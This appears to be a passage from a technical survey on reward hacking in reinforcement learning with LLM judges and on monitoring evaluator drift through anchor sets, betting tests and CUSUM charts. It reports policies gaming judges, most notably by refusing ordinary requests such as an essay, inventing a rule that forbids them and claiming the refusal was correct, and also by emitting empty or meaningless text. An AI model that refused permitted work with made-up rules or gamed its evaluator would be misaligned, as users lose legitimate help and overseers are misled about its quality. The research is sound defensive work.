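In all four runs, the signal closely followed the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that rise and then level off often correlate strongly, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, the signal and the panel's scores peaked within 100 steps of each other. With the weak judge, both peaked around the middle of training, while the training reward peaked at or near the end.

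The practical benefit was small in these runs. Across the three policy sizes, stopping when the signal peaked gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below when stopping at the training reward's peak. The difference could be larger in a longer run, where a policy has more time to get worse.

The signal also can't measure anything the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the signal kept improving to the end, yet judges without the rubric preferred the untrained policy's answers on most prompts.

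### Judges with nearly equal agreement and opposite results

Liu and colleagues tested whether a judge's agreement with a better judge on fixed data predicts what happens when the first judge supplies the rewards. Their gold-standard judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which Mahmoud and colleagues used as their strong training judge. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models as judges on its scores for about 164,000 examples. Some of these models gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first.

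They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure each judge's agreement with the gold judge on 738 other examples. Then they trained policies with each judge and had the gold judge score the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

| Training judge | Alpha | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 0.897 | Rose, then fell |
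| 8B, reasoning, not trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 0.860 | Stayed low or fell |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 0.859 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 0.893 | Rose to a high level |

All five values are above 0.80, the common cut-off for reliable coding. Two judges with nearly the same alpha had opposite results, and the policies exploited the judge with the highest alpha. Larger judges without reasoning only delayed the exploitation, and a KL penalty did not prevent it either. The training judges' own scores did not reveal the exploitation, because almost all the policies ended up scoring close to the maximum of 9.

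Policies also did better under the gold judge when they were trained with an 8B judge that wrote more reasoning. A version that wrote about 200 tokens of reasoning produced better policies than one that wrote about 43, and a version that wrote nearly 1,000 produced the best.

However, the gold judge gave high scores to bad answers. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from a Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge, and all used the same trick. The policy refused the request, invented a rule that prohibited it, and added a note that the refusal was correct. When a user asked for a 350-word essay on habits for success, the policy replied that it wasn't allowed to write essays. The gold judge treated the invented rule as real and gave the refusal a 9.

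The gold judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, so a shorter experiment might not have revealed the trick. The researchers revised the judge's prompt several times to warn against such responses, but the judge still failed to detect them.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model, the eight-billion-parameter Llama policy scored 89.6%, just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, and policies trained from two other models did not do as well on Arena-Hard.

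The policy therefore still exploited the reasoning judges, producing responses that the gold judge overrated too. The reasoning judges may have acquired the gold judge's weaknesses by training on its written reasoning, which would explain why the judge without that training had a different result. But this doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 also overrated the same responses, so some of these weaknesses are probably common to many language models.

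### Why agreement on fixed data predicts poorly

A policy can build on very rare responses, which a test set of mostly typical responses is likely to miss. A type of response that makes up one in 10,000 would be missing from 93% of random test sets with 738 examples. In a run of 9.8 million rollouts, it would appear about 980 times even if training never made it more common. Even if one such response appeared in the test set and the judge got it badly wrong, alpha would hardly change.

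Agreement figures also include many easy verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on about 92% of criteria before training, yet 15% to 28% of its new credits during training were wrong. New credits are a small share of all verdicts, but they show what the policy is learning to do.

Huang and colleagues found that a judge can become more accurate on fixed data but less useful in training. They fine-tuned a small model to recognise correct mathematics answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. After fine-tuning, the model recognised 62% of the correct answers, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. But when the fine-tuned model helped supply the rewards, the best policy averaged 55.6% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.3% when the original model did.

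After about 450 steps, the fine-tuned judge's rewards jumped, but GPT-4o's scores for the same policy did not, and by the end of the run they had dropped steeply. The policy had learned to output a single symbol or long stretches of meaningless text, which the judge accepted.

The version without fine-tuning had similar weaknesses. Huang and colleagues tested it with 13 types of misleading answer and singled out six as representative. For four of those six, it accepted the misleading answers more than 20% of the time. The policy never exploited these weaknesses during training, perhaps because it wasn't capable enough. So when one policy doesn't exploit an evaluator, that is only weak evidence that a stronger policy won't.

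In the same study, a judge trained to give a verdict without written reasoning stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's average reward throughout training. This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' results, where policies exploited every judge that didn't reason. The tasks may explain the difference, since Huang and colleagues' judge compared an answer with a known correct one, which leaves less room for manipulation than rating an open-ended response.

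Gupta and Joshi describe other runs in which policies ended up writing empty responses, or the same stock phrase for almost every prompt, because the judge gave these outputs credit. In one experiment, five of ten runs that differed only in their random seed collapsed this way, so developers who tried the judge in a single run would have had an even chance of seeing nothing wrong.

### A habit that reached released models

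Developers rarely publish accounts of how a reward shaped a released model. One exception is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), which explains why its models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1.

OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. For the same problems, its researchers compared responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses that did not. The reward scored the responses with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they examined. A reward unaffected by the words would be expected to do so in about half.

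The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as in other responses. During training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy instructions, even though the reward applied only to responses with them.

Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the reward changed during training, so this looks like a policy learning what a fixed reward scores highly. This example is weaker evidence about error rates, because OpenAI did not publish how often the reward was wrong at different points in training.

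The habit could also pass from one model to the next. Developers reuse some of a model's responses as examples for later fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. A model trained on such examples already has the habit when its own reinforcement learning begins, so any reward that favours the habit has more instances of it to reinforce.

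OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. It never had a Nerdy option, but it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress these mentions.

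## Monitoring the evaluator during the run

Evaluator change and response shift can raise the same error rates but need different repairs, so an auditor has to measure them separately, using two ongoing checks. In the first, the evaluator re-scores an anchor set throughout the run. In the second, a reference panel re-scores a sample of the policy's latest rollouts, and the auditor compares the panel's verdicts with the evaluator verdicts used as rewards.

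Projects with human raters run similar checks. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) describes trend scoring, in which raters re-score responses from an earlier occasion to show whether the scoring has become stricter or more lenient. In *Does Being In-Person Matter?* (Basha, Cai and colleagues, 2024), the people coding family videos typically received two reliability videos per weekly or biweekly meeting and two or three to code individually, so nearly half of the coding went into checks. A training run can get by with checking less than 1% of its rollouts, because even a tiny share of ten million is a large sample.

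### Why one stream is not enough

Suppose an evaluator credits 5% of bad responses at the start of a run. The table shows the result each stream would give after each of four developments.

| What happens | False positives on anchors | False positives on fresh rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 5% |
| An update makes the evaluator more lenient | 12% | 12% |
| The policy's mistakes become harder to spot | 5% | 12% |
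| An update makes the evaluator more lenient, but the policy drops a habit that used to fool it | 12% | 5% |

An auditor with only the anchors would not notice that the policy's mistakes had become harder to spot. With only the fresh rollouts, the auditor couldn't tell which of two causes had produced the 12%, and would miss the update if the policy's change happened to offset it.

If both rates rise, both causes may be contributing. Developers who saved the original evaluator can separate them by having it score the fresh rollouts too. Suppose the current version credits 16% of the bad rollouts and the original version credits 12%. Since the original credited 5% at the start, response shift accounts for seven points of the increase and evaluator change for four. Without a saved version, developers can only estimate the split roughly from the anchors, because an update may change the evaluator's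 scores on the policy's new kinds of responses differently from its scores on the anchor set.

### Betting on the gap

Li's *Who Drifted*, from June 2026, describes a statistical test for the anchor stream. In Li's main setup, a judge scores a stream of answers on several attributes, each from 0 to 1, and after every fifth answer it re-scores one anchor drawn at random. If the anchor's human label is $h$ and the judge now gives it $y$, the gap statistic is

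$$g = \frac{y - h + 1}{2}$$

The gap is 0.5 when the judge's score matches the label. A score of 0.8 for an anchor labelled 0.7 gives a gap of 0.55. The baseline $q$ is the average gap over the whole set before monitoring starts, so a judge that has always scored slightly too high doesn't set off an alarm.

The test works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the gap has moved. To test for greater leniency, each re-scored anchor multiplies the gambler's wealth by

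$$e = 1 + \lambda\,(g - q)$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the bet. A parallel bet with the sign reversed tests for greater strictness. The program sets each bet before it sees the new score, using only earlier gaps, and bets more when those gaps have consistently departed from the baseline. A cap on the bet keeps wealth from becoming negative.

With a baseline of 0.5 and a bet of 1, a gap of 0.55 multiplies wealth by 1.05 and a gap of 0.45 multiplies it by 0.95. If the judge hasn't changed and the two gaps are equally common, wealth doesn't grow. If every anchor now scores 0.1 too high, wealth reaches 100 after 95 re-scores.

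The alarm threshold is $2R/\alpha$, where $R$ is the number of attributes and $\alpha$ is the false alarm probability the auditor will accept. For five attributes and a 10% false alarm probability, the threshold is 100.

The auditor may inspect this test after every score because each bet is fair while the judge stays the same, meaning that its expected multiplier is 1 whatever its size. By Ville's inequality, the chance that a fair game starting with one unit will ever reach 100 is at most 1%. Five attributes and two directions make ten such games, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%, however long the run lasts and however often anyone looks. With ordinary tests, the chance of a false alarm grows with each test. At the 5% level, 20 independent tests of a stable judge have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

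### What the test caught

Li simulated streams of 1,200 items from two datasets, one of chatbot answers and one of summaries. After 300 items, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash to imitate a silent version change. Li ran each setting 60 times.

| Anchors | One re-score every | Re-scores after the change | Caught, chatbot answers | Caught, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
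| 50 | 20 items | 45 | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | 8 items | about 112 | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | 5 items | 180 | 100% | 83% |

The size of the anchor set and the rate of re-scoring changed together, so these results can't show which mattered more. The number of re-scores clearly mattered, though. Even with 200 anchors, the typical alarm on chatbot answers came 498 items after the change, when the judge had re-scored about 100 anchors. In a comparison with other methods, Li lists 97% for the setting that caught all 60 changes, apparently because two of the alarms came before the change.

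The usual industry practice, according to Li, is to repeat a simple significance test on a rolling window after every new observation. When nothing had changed, this practice gave false alarms on 75% of the chatbot streams and 67% of the summary streams, compared with 3% for the betting test. An older change detector, calibrated on stable streams, also kept false alarms low, but it caught the version change in only 8% of the chatbot runs and 40% of the summary runs.

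The whole monitor cost about 0.64 times as much as having the strong judge score every item. Of that 0.64, a cheap judge that scored everything accounted for 0.125, the strong judge's sample of new items for about 0.30, and the anchors for 0.20. In a training run, the evaluator already scores every rollout, so a developer would add only the cost of the anchor calls. Re-scoring an anchor for every fifth rollout would be wasteful in a run like Liu and colleagues', because it would add about 1,600 calls per step. Re-scoring 200 anchors every 25 steps would add only 0.1% to the evaluator's work, and each check would provide about twice as many re-scores as it typically took to trigger Li's alarm.

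Li tested the method on product evaluation, not reinforcement learning. The simulation used stored scores, so an unchanged judge always gave the same item the same score. A live evaluator's scores vary between calls, so a baseline from one pass is slightly wrong, and over a long run that error could register as drift. Averaging ten passes gives a much better baseline. Li also paired the anchors with a monitor for falling product quality. In reinforcement learning the policy is supposed to change, so the fresh stream has to track the evaluator's error rates instead.

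Anchors that are slow to raise an alarm can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. In a test with a larger, artificial change in the judge and only 50 anchors, the quality monitor raised its alarm long before the anchors did, and Li's rule identified the product as the cause in 48 of 60 runs. An auditor of a training run can avoid this by re-scoring the whole anchor set as soon as the fresh stream raises an alarm, before deciding on the cause.

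### Changes that an average hides

Li's test tracks averages, which can stay almost the same even when many individual scores change. After the version change, the average correctness score on the chatbot dataset moved by only 0.008, but 30% of the answers got a different score.

The Gemma upgrade that Zhang and Yang tested had a similar effect. It barely changed the average score, but the new version scored the weakest third of proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than the old version did, and the strongest third 0.43 standard deviations higher. An auditor should therefore compare old and new scores separately for weak and strong anchors.

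The anchor set should contain several responses per prompt so the auditor can see whether the judge's ranking of them has changed. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) suggests comparing the judge's earlier and current rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Four responses form six pairs, so if one pair reverses order, tau is 5/6 − 1/6, or 0.67.

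Whether a tau of 0.67 is low depends on how much the scores vary when the same evaluator is rerun. Before an upgrade, Zhang and Yang treat the ranking as changed if tau between versions is lower than tau between repeated passes of each version, and the scores as bunched up if more than half of them are identical. They chose these thresholds by convention and formalised them after collecting most of their data, so the thresholds are only a starting point.

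### Building the anchor set

The number of anchors depends on the smallest shift that the auditor wants to detect. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the change in an anchor's score and $\delta$ is that smallest average shift, then

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\left(\frac{s}{\delta}\right)^2$$

anchors have an 80% chance of revealing it in a test at the 5% level. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, which compared versions of essay judges on a scale from 0 to 1,000, $s$ was between 47 and 104 points. If $s$ is 100, about 200 anchors can detect a shift of 20 points, and about 30 can detect a shift of 50.

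In the study's tests, re-scoring 20 essays detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, but the smallest change, 19 points, needed about 100 essays. Tracking a judge's agreement with human scores was less efficient. With 20 essays, it detected a 133-point shift only 77% of the time, and it could not show whether the judge had become stricter or more lenient.

When the evaluator re-scores the whole anchor set, the human labels don't affect the average change in its scores. The labels are still needed to tell whether a change made the evaluator better or worse. About half of the anchors should be bad responses, because a random sample may contain too few of them to estimate a false-positive rate.

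The policy can't alter a stored response, so the main danger is that the evaluator or its developers adapt to the anchors. Developers could cause this by fine-tuning the evaluator on the anchors, using them as examples in the scoring prompt, or rewording the prompt until the evaluator scores them correctly. The evaluator would then score the anchors more accurately than other responses. Developers should also keep the anchors' prompts out of the policy's training data and must never use the anchors' scores in a training update. A sealed set of 50 more anchors, which the auditor scores only a few times during the run, can show whether the evaluator has adapted to the main set.

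Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes mixing expert-scored responses into the pool that human raters score. Anchors can likewise go through the evaluator's normal queue without being marked as checks.

### How many fresh rollouts to score

To compare an evaluator's false-positive rate at two checks, an auditor needs enough bad responses at each. If the rate rises from $p_1$ to $p_2$, the number needed per check is

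$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

for 80% power at the 5% level. For a rise from 5% to 10%, this gives about 430.

| Rise in false positives | Bad responses per check | Rollouts if 50% are bad | Rollouts if 10% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 7.5% | about 1,470 | 2,940 | 14,700 |
| 5% to 10% | about 430 | 860 | 4,300 |
| 5% to 15% | about 140 | 280 | 1,400 |
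| 20% to 30% | about 290 | 580 | 2,900 |

As the policy improves, bad responses become rarer, so each check needs more rollouts to collect enough of them. A large sample before training reduces this later work if it establishes the evaluator's starting error rate on bad responses precisely. Each later check then only has to test one rate against a fixed value, which is the simpler problem in NIST's *Sample sizes required*. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% this way takes about 185 bad responses per check.

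These figures assume independent errors, so the auditor should take only one rollout per prompt.

A rubric evaluator needs far fewer rollouts, because each response contains several unmet criteria. With 26 criteria per response and 30% of them unmet, 55 responses contain about 430 unmet criteria. But the evaluator's errors within one response are probably correlated, and if the correlation is 0.2, about 130 responses are needed instead of 55. The 300 test prompts per domain that Mahmoud and colleagues used to track the exploitation rate are therefore a reasonable sample for a rubric evaluator, but would be too few for an evaluator that gives one verdict per response.

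The sample should come mainly from rollouts whose rewards trained the policy, since the evaluator's errors on those rollouts are the ones that affected it. A smaller sample from held-out prompts can show whether the evaluator makes the same errors outside the training set.

### When the panel makes mistakes

The fresh stream also depends on the panel being right, and the panel's mistakes matter more as bad responses become rarer. Suppose the panel recognises every bad response but wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. Suppose also that the evaluator credits 5% of bad responses and 90% of good ones throughout the run, and that the two make errors independently.

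| Per 1,000 rollouts | Half are good | 90% are good |
|---|---|---|
| Bad responses | 500 | 100 |
| Bad responses that the evaluator credits | 25 | 5 |
| Good responses that the panel wrongly rejects | 25 | 45 |
| Those among them that the evaluator credits | 22.5 | 40.5 |
| Apparent false-positive rate | 9% | 31% |

An auditor who trusted the panel would see the apparent false-positive rate more than triple because the policy had improved, even though the evaluator's real rate stayed at 5%.

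Experts can correct this by reviewing only the 45 or so rollouts, out of 1,000, that the evaluator credited and the panel rejected. In this example, they would find that about 40 deserved the credit. Requiring all panel members to reject a response before it counts as bad also helps, but the auditor will then miss some bad responses.

Neither step helps when the same trick fools both the evaluator and the panel, as the invented refusals in Liu and colleagues' runs fooled their gold judge. To catch such a trick, experts have to read some randomly chosen rollouts without seeing anyone else's verdict. If a trick appears in 5% of rollouts, a random sample of 40 has an 87% chance of including it at least once.

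### Adding up evidence across checks

A 1,200-step run with a check every 25 steps has 48 checks. If each check used a separate test at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 91%. Separate tests also ignore patterns across checks, and several small rises in a row may be stronger evidence than a single large rise.

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart solves both problems. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes using one to track how often clinicians disagree with a language model judge on audited cases. To watch for a rise in false positives from 5% to 10%, the chart starts at zero, and each bad response changes the total by

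$$\ln\frac{0.10}{0.05} = +0.69 \;\text{ if credited,} \qquad \ln\frac{0.90}{0.95} = -0.054 \;\text{ if rejected}$$

The total never falls below zero, and it tends to return there while the true rate is 5%. At 10%, it rises by about 0.021 per bad response, so it reaches an alarm threshold of 9 after roughly 440 bad responses. These can come from several checks.

The CUSUM chart is closely related to Li's betting test. Each step adds the logarithm of a fair bet's payoff, and the chart resets the gambler's wealth to one unit whenever it falls below that. The resets keep the chart ready to respond to a change after a stable period of any length, but they also remove the guarantee against ever giving a false alarm. With a threshold of 9 and 300 bad responses at each of 48 checks, the chance of a false alarm over the whole run is about 3%. An auditor should confirm this by simulating a stable evaluator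 with the run's actual error rates.

### Tasks, difficulty and how often to check

Overall figures can hide a problem that affects only one kind of task. When Li simulated a mild drop in quality in only one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, even when the strong judge scored 30% of the items. Separate monitors for each topic detected it with the same budget.

The fresh sample should therefore have a fixed number of rollouts from each task and difficulty level. The auditor should define difficulty by the starting policy's success rate on each prompt and keep that definition for the whole run. If difficulty depended on the current policy's success rate, prompts would change levels as the policy learned. Because the sample doesn't reflect how common each group is, the auditor has to calculate the overall error rate by weighting each group's rate by its share of the bad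 responses in training.

Each group can have its own CUSUM chart, but a small group's chart detects only large drifts quickly. With 50 bad responses per check, it takes about nine checks to detect a rise from 5% to 10%, but it detects a rise to 30% by the second check.

How often to check the evaluator depends on how fast the policy exploits an error. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. In almost every run, the planted habit became at least 40% more common over the next 100 steps. Checking every 25 steps would give about four checks in that period, while checking every 200 steps could miss it. Checks can be less frequent in a run with a lower learning rate or smaller updates, because the policy changes less per step.

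Comparing training steps also finds habits that are easy to miss when each step is examined separately. The same study gave AI monitors the training logs of six runs in which the policy had exploited a planted bias. Two monitors that examined each step separately missed the exploitation in three of the runs. An AI agent that compared early and late rollouts found it in all six, and its estimates of when the exploitation started were mostly close. Because every run contained exploitation, these results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

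### When anchors, labels and panels age

Anchors from the start of a run become less representative as the policy's writing changes, so the auditor can add a labelled batch of recent rollouts every few hundred steps and keep the old batches. A new batch can reveal only evaluator changes that happen after it is added. Comparing batches also provides a second check on response shift. If the current evaluator credits 5% of the bad responses in the oldest batch and 20% of those in the newest, the newer mistakes are harder for it to catch.

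Labels can go out of date when medical guidance changes or someone revises the rubric. As Li points out, the anchors will still show that the judge and the labels disagree, but the judge may not be what changed. The remedy is to relabel the affected anchors, compute a new baseline, and record both dates.

The panel can change as well, especially if its members run on a provider's servers. During the essay study, the provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4, so the study got no response from it on any of the 12 essays used to check whether the judges had changed. Having the panel re-score the anchors regularly would reveal less obvious changes. Including at least one open-weight model preserves some continuity if a provider withdraws the others. Even an unchanged panel can become less accurate as the policy's mistakes get subtler, and only expert labels on recent rollouts can show this.

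### A monitoring plan for one run

The plan below is for a run as large as Liu and colleagues', with 1,200 steps and 8,192 rollouts per step, but with a rubric evaluator. The prompts fall into six groups, one for each combination of three tasks and two difficulty levels.

| When | What to do | What raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Experts label 200 anchors, four responses to each of 50 prompts, about half of them bad. The evaluator scores each anchor ten times. The panel scores 900 rollouts from the starting policy. | An error rate too high to start training |
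| Every 25 steps | The evaluator re-scores all anchors. | The betting test reaches 40, tau within prompts falls below its retest value, or more than half of the scores are identical |
| Every 25 steps | A panel of three models scores 300 rollouts, 50 per group and one per prompt. Experts review up to 20 credits that the whole panel rejects. | A CUSUM chart reaches 9, overall or for one group |
| Every 100 steps | Experts label 40 random rollouts without seeing any verdicts. The panel re-scores the original 200 anchors. | A habit that both the evaluator and the panel credit wrongly, or a shift in the panel's scores |
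| After steps 300, 600 and 900 | Experts label 50 recent rollouts, which join the anchor set. | A much higher false-positive rate on the newest batch |

The betting threshold is 40 (2 ÷ 0.05) because the test monitors one score, the total reward, in two directions with a 5% chance of a false alarm. For the CUSUM charts, the auditor randomly picks one criterion in each response from those the whole panel marks as unmet, which gives nearly 300 separate observations per check. If experts review only some of the disputed credits, the chart has to use an estimate for the rest. If the starting false-positive rate isn't 5%, the chart's steps and threshold need recalculating.

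The evaluator makes about 16,700 extra calls for the anchors, less than 0.2% of its work in the run. The panel makes about 53,000 calls, which cost about $530, not counting any written explanations. This uses the earlier estimate of about one cent for 2,000 tokens of input to Claude Opus 4.6. Experts make up to 1,800 judgments, which take 150 hours at five minutes each. Their time is the main expense, so a team with a small budget should reduce the panel's sample last.

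The log should make it possible to reconstruct any score and any alarm. It should contain:

- **For every evaluator call:** the training step, the prompt, the full response, the complete request, the versions of the model, rubric, scoring prompt and parser, the sampling settings, the raw output and the final score.
- **For every check:** which rollouts the program drew and how likely each was to be drawn, each panel member's separate verdict, the experts' decisions, the counts behind each error rate and the current value of every chart.
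- **For every change to the evaluator:** what changed, who changed it, the first step it affected, and the scores of the same rollouts before and after.
- **For every alarm:** which stream raised it, what the other stream showed at that step, and what the team decided.
- **For the run as a whole:** false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end, and a trusted reward plotted beside the training reward. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both.

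The team should also record the alarm thresholds in the log before the first step. Otherwise, they will be tempted to raise a threshold when an alarm would interrupt a run whose rewards are still rising.

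## Repairing a run after the evaluator has drifted

After an alarm, a team may have to repair both the evaluator and the policy. Fixing the evaluator makes future rewards more accurate, but the policy keeps whatever it learned from the earlier rewards.

### Confirming the alarm and dating the onset

To rule out a false alarm, the reference panel scores a new sample of rollouts from the same steps, because the sample that set off the alarm may have looked bad by chance. The evaluator also re-scores the whole anchor set.

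The team then needs to know when the problem began. If the anchors' scores moved, the team may find a new model version, prompt or parser in the log at that point. Response shift leaves no such entry, but a simple estimate of when it began is the last check at which the CUSUM chart was at zero.

Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, add a margin of error for the starting time. Their method tests each possible starting time by checking whether the data look normal before it and changed after it, and keeps the times that the test doesn't reject. It works with any alarm rule, but its guarantee holds only if the change came before the alarm. They prove that no method can avoid this condition when the alarm rule, like a CUSUM chart, is certain to give a false alarm eventually. The method also assumes an abrupt change, whereas a habit can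 spread over a hundred steps. The auditor can narrow the range of starting times by having the panel score more stored rollouts from between the checks.

### Finding out whether the policy was affected

Incorrect rewards do not always harm the policy. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained policies on simple programming problems whose original tests accept some wrong programs. Two sets of runs used identical tasks, random seeds and compute, but only one set used the original tests for its rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that these tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, while accuracy on held-out problems differed by only 0.20 between the two sets.

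A team can copy this design by training two copies of the last checkpoint before the onset for perhaps 50 steps, one with the drifted evaluator and one with the repaired one, and having the panel score both. Another test needs no further training: the panel compares that checkpoint with the current policy on the same held-out prompts. This shows whether the policy got worse, but not how much it would have improved with accurate rewards.

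### Why re-scoring does not repair the weights

Retraining a human coder makes later coding consistent again, but someone still has to recode the earlier material, as another coder did for Deinzer and colleagues' toothbrushing videos. Recoding was enough to repair the data because the first coder's records had not affected how the parents brushed their teeth.

A wrong reward at step 500 changes the weights, the changed policy generates the rollouts for step 501, and those rollouts determine the next update. Correcting the logged rewards afterwards doesn't undo any of this. Developers can't simply subtract the bad updates either, because every later update was computed from weights that the bad ones had already changed. Retraining on the old rollouts with corrected rewards is also a poor fix, because GRPO is meant to learn from responses that the current policy has just generated.

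Re-scoring is still useful for choosing a checkpoint, because it shows the policy's actual progress. It also protects later models. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that fine-tuned six models on data in which only 1.2% of responses exploited the checker. Two of the six began exploiting it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. Selecting the fine-tuning data by true reward removed the problem.

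Re-scoring 200 steps of a run like Liu and colleagues' means judging about 1.6 million rollouts. At the prices used earlier, the input tokens would cost about $500 with GPT-OSS-120B or $16,000 with Claude Opus 4.6.

### Continue, roll back or restart

The most relevant experiment is in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025). They trained a small policy, Pythia-410M, in four rounds. In each round, a much larger reward model, used in place of people, compared pairs of the latest policy's answers. Wolf and colleagues trained a new small reward model on these comparisons, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They tried starting each round from the original policy, the previous round's final policy, or a mixture of earlier weights.

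Starting again from the original policy was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round exploited the reward model again in the second round and never recovered. Their average score from the large reward model stayed at or below zero in the last two rounds, while policies that started afresh, with the data combined in the same way, improved every round. Mixing weights gave steady improvement, but the worst runs didn't recover, and the results remained below those from starting afresh. Wolf and colleagues suggest that long training had made the continued policies' responses less varied, which leaves fewer good responses for a better reward model to reinforce.

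These results give reason to be wary of continuing, but the policy was tiny and had trained far past the point where exploitation began. A team that catches the problem within 100 steps has less to undo. Wolf and colleagues didn't test returning to a checkpoint from the middle of a run, which is what a rollback usually means.

Using more compute does not remove the need to repair the evaluator. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small Qwen models with deliberately noisy rewards, and the loss of accuracy persisted even with many more rollouts per prompt.

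| What the checks show | What to do once the evaluator is repaired |
|---|---|
| The panel's scores kept rising, and no bad habit spread | Continue |
| The panel's scores stalled or fell, or a habit spread, after a known step | Roll back to a checkpoint from before that step |
| The problem began early, or no sound checkpoint exists | Restart |

The repair has to come first, or the same evaluator will probably teach the same habit again.

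### Correcting rewards for known error rates

If a team knows the evaluator's false-positive rate $f_+$ and false-negative rate $f_-$, it can replace each yes-or-no reward $r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - f_+}{1 - f_+ - f_-} = \frac{r - f_+}{J}$$

If the evaluator has a 20% false positive rate and a 10% false negative rate, the corrected reward is 1.14 instead of 1 for a response it accepts, and −0.29 instead of 0 for one it rejects. Averaged over the evaluator's random errors, the reward is then 1 for good responses and 0 for bad ones.

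This correction shifts and rescales all the rewards in a group equally, so normalisation in ordinary GRPO would cancel it. The correction therefore has to act after normalisation. El Mansouri and colleagues either skip the division by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, or divide by an estimate of the error-free standard deviation. If half of the responses are good, the second option raises the advantage gap in this example from 1.41 to 2.0, the value a perfect evaluator would give.

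The correction can't identify which verdicts were wrong. With Dr. GRPO and one pair of error rates for all prompts, it only multiplies every advantage by $1/J$, or 1.43 here. For a simple gradient update, raising the learning rate by 43% and cutting the KL penalty by 30% would have the same effect.

With real reward models, the correction raised accuracy by 0.1 to 6.7 points on two small policies, but some of that may be chance. El Mansouri and colleagues also tried applying the formula before normalisation, which by their own mathematics is the same as no correction. Accuracy was 3.7 points lower than without correction in one comparison and 0.8 points higher in the other. The drop looks more like variation between runs, though they take it as evidence that the adjustment to the standard deviation is necessary. The full correction gained 2.7 and 2.8 points in the same comparisons, which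 is less than the drop.

Labelling is the main burden. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside a fifth of their mathematics dataset, about 1,500 examples, to estimate the error rates. Half of these were correct answers they had altered to be wrong, and a policy's own mistakes may be harder to catch. They estimated the rates only once, but a team whose evaluator is drifting would have to keep measuring them.

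In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a version of the correction that needs only the false-negative rate. According to Gupta and Joshi, a small model can estimate this rate during training by rechecking about 10% of the rejected answers. With real checkers, Cai and colleagues' corrections improved results by 1.2 to 2.8 points.

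Zhu and Kang gave this version the true error rates and trained on data in which half of the labels were the model's own wrong answers. It did no better than plain GRPO. It also gave no consistent gains when they trained on database questions with human labelling errors, and its policies were 5.1% to 16.3% less accurate than policies trained on corrected labels.

The formula assumes that errors are random, but a wrong label causes the same error every time. On a mislabelled question, the checker rejects every correct answer, so $f_-$ is 1 and $J$ equals $-f_+$, which is negative whenever the policy sometimes gives the labelled answer. On a correctly labelled question, $J$ is close to 1. A correction based on the average rates strengthens the harmful updates along with the useful ones. An exploited feature causes the same problem, because a bad response that contains it still earns as much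 as a good one. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against exploitable errors.

### Replacing or retraining the evaluator

A more accurate evaluator often improves training less than its accuracy on fixed data suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite xVerify, a model that recognises correct mathematics answers far better than the rule-based checker Math-Verify but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. Two other systems use a model to recheck answers that a rule-based checker rejects. One gained 2.6 to 2.8 points with 6% more time per step, and the other gained 2.3 points with 25.7% more training time.

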